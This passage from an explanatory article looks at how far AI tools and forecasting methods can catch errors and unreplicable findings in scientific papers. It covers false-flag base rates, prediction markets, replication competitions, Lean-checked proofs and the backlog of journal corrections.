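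Rerunning an analysis requires the data, and SCORE found data available for only 24% of 600 papers, according to the Center for Open Science. Rerunning the analysis also can't show that the data are genuine. An agent given the insurance spreadsheet from the signing-first study would presumably have reproduced the published result.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 5% of papers have a serious error, and a tool flags 80% of those papers and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 papers, it would flag 40 of the 50 with a serious error and 95 of the 950 without one. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, would be correct.

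If an editor needs ten hours to investigate each flag, the 135 flags will take 1,350 hours, including 950 on sound papers. Most flagged papers are sound, so the editor can't treat a flag as proof of a serious error. Flags still help the editor decide where to look, because a flagged paper is six times as likely as a randomly chosen one to have a serious error. An unflagged paper has about a 1% chance of having one.

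The result depends heavily on how common serious errors are and how often the tool flags sound papers. The table keeps the detection rate at 80%.

| Papers with a serious error | Sound papers wrongly flagged | Correct flags per 1,000 papers | Wrong flags per 1,000 papers | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 5% | 1% | 40 | 10 | 81% |
| 20% | 10% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
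| 0.2% | 10% | 2 | 100 | 2% |

The last row uses roughly the share of papers that journals now retract. If a tool looked only for papers that bad and caught four out of five of them, almost all the papers it flagged would still be false alarms.

This is consistent with the 83.2% that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed. They counted mistakes of any size, which are so common that even an imprecise tool will often be right. An editor deciding whether to retract a paper is looking for mistakes serious enough to justify retraction, which are much rarer.

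Requiring two tools to agree would reduce the number of wrong flags. If a second tool had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 32 of the 40 correct flags and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones, so 77% of the remaining flags would be right. But 18 of the 50 papers with serious errors would go unflagged. Real tools make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

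### Forecasting which findings will replicate

A paper may report a chance finding without containing a mistake that a checker could find. Replicating every finding would be too expensive, so researchers have tried to forecast which ones would fail to replicate. One method is a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if a finding replicates. A price of 70 cents implies a roughly 70% chance that the finding will replicate.

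*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects that used prediction markets and surveys, and found that scientists can partly predict which findings will replicate. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that the markets were right in 73% of cases and the surveys in 66%.

SCORE repeated this on a larger scale, with forecasts for 3,000 papers. One team used surveys and markets, and another had small groups discuss each claim before giving their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that the first method was right 73% of the time and the second 68%. These rates are close to the earlier results, but the test used only 37 replications, so either figure could be off by about 15 percentage points. The Center for Open Science gives higher figures, 76% and 78%,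 based on the best-performing measure for each method.

SCORE's three automated systems did worse. They were designed to predict experts' judgements, and *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that they matched those judgements modestly well but could not distinguish findings that replicated from findings that didn't.

Newer systems have improved. Starting in 2025, the Center for Open Science ran a public competition in three rounds to forecast whether claims would replicate. It scored teams with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second, when 78% of the claims they rated highest replicated, compared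 with 33% of those they rated lowest. In the third round, which had only 41 claims and moved to health behaviour, 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25.

A much simpler method may do nearly as well. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* found that a market's starting prices, based only on p-values, were right 76% of the time, compared with 69% after trading. Vu and Faridani propose a statistical measure as a cheap alternative to markets.

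None of these forecasts is accurate enough to justify a notice on a paper, but they could help researchers find more failures with the same number of replications. In the competition's second round, about 45% of all claims failed to replicate, compared with about 67% of the claims that the teams rated lowest.

### From proofs to long-term health

In mathematics, a reader can often determine whether a flagged error is real without new data. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in a proof from his own 2023 paper, part of which he had long doubted.

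A proof assistant such as Lean checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the definitions and earlier results. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. A reader can trust the steps of a Lean proof without trusting the model, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

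An AI tool could find an arithmetic mistake on the day a study appears, but it can't check whether a diet prevents heart disease over twenty years just by reading the paper. If the result is due to chance, only more patients and more years will reveal it, so faster reading can't shorten that part of the lag.

Even published values that are easy to test can stay wrong for decades if nobody has a reason to test them. The chemist Sebastian Pios noticed that an AI model's boiling points repeatedly differed from those in a widely used reference database. Qazinform reports that he first assumed the model was wrong, but the original papers showed that the errors were in the database. Some of the incorrect measurements came from century-old studies.

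### Faster detection, slower correction

These tools reduce the lag most when authors use them before publication, because a mistake corrected then never enters the literature. Google offered its tool to authors submitting to ICML, a machine learning conference, and STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and the tool reviewed more than 4,700 manuscripts. Jayaram and colleagues report that, of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% said the tool had found a significant gap in their theory, and 31% ran new experiments as a result. Only 65% called the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond.

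When an AI tool flags an error in a published paper, the detection lag ends only if someone makes the flag public. One ICLR paper from 2020 contains an error that invalidates three of its four main theoretical results. Bianchi and colleagues describe the error in detail but identify the paper only by conference, year and subject, so its readers still have no warning. Castillo-Ramirez says that mathematicians often know about mistakes that nobody has corrected in public.

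Publishing every flag could lengthen the correction lag. Suppose a journal's editors can resolve 60 concerns a year and readers send them 50. If a tool adds the 135 flags from the earlier example each year, the backlog will grow by 125 a year. After two years, 250 concerns will be waiting, more than four years' work, and a well-founded complaint may wait behind dozens of false alarms. If experts checked the flags first and passed on only the 40 correct ones, the backlog would grow by 30 a year, but someone would have to pay the experts.

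Software could also reduce the persistence of unsound findings by finding more replication studies for tools such as FORRT's browser extension to display. *Automatically Finding and Categorizing Replication Studies* (de Ruiter, 2023) describes a simple program that was fairly good at recognising replication studies from their text, but little better than chance at predicting which original papers would fail to replicate.

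Editors can act most quickly on possible errors that are easy to verify. In one test, Google's tool constructed a counterexample that disproved a paper's main theorem. A mathematician can check the counterexample without repeating the whole review. But checking a suspicion that a trial's patients never existed still requires writing to the hospital.
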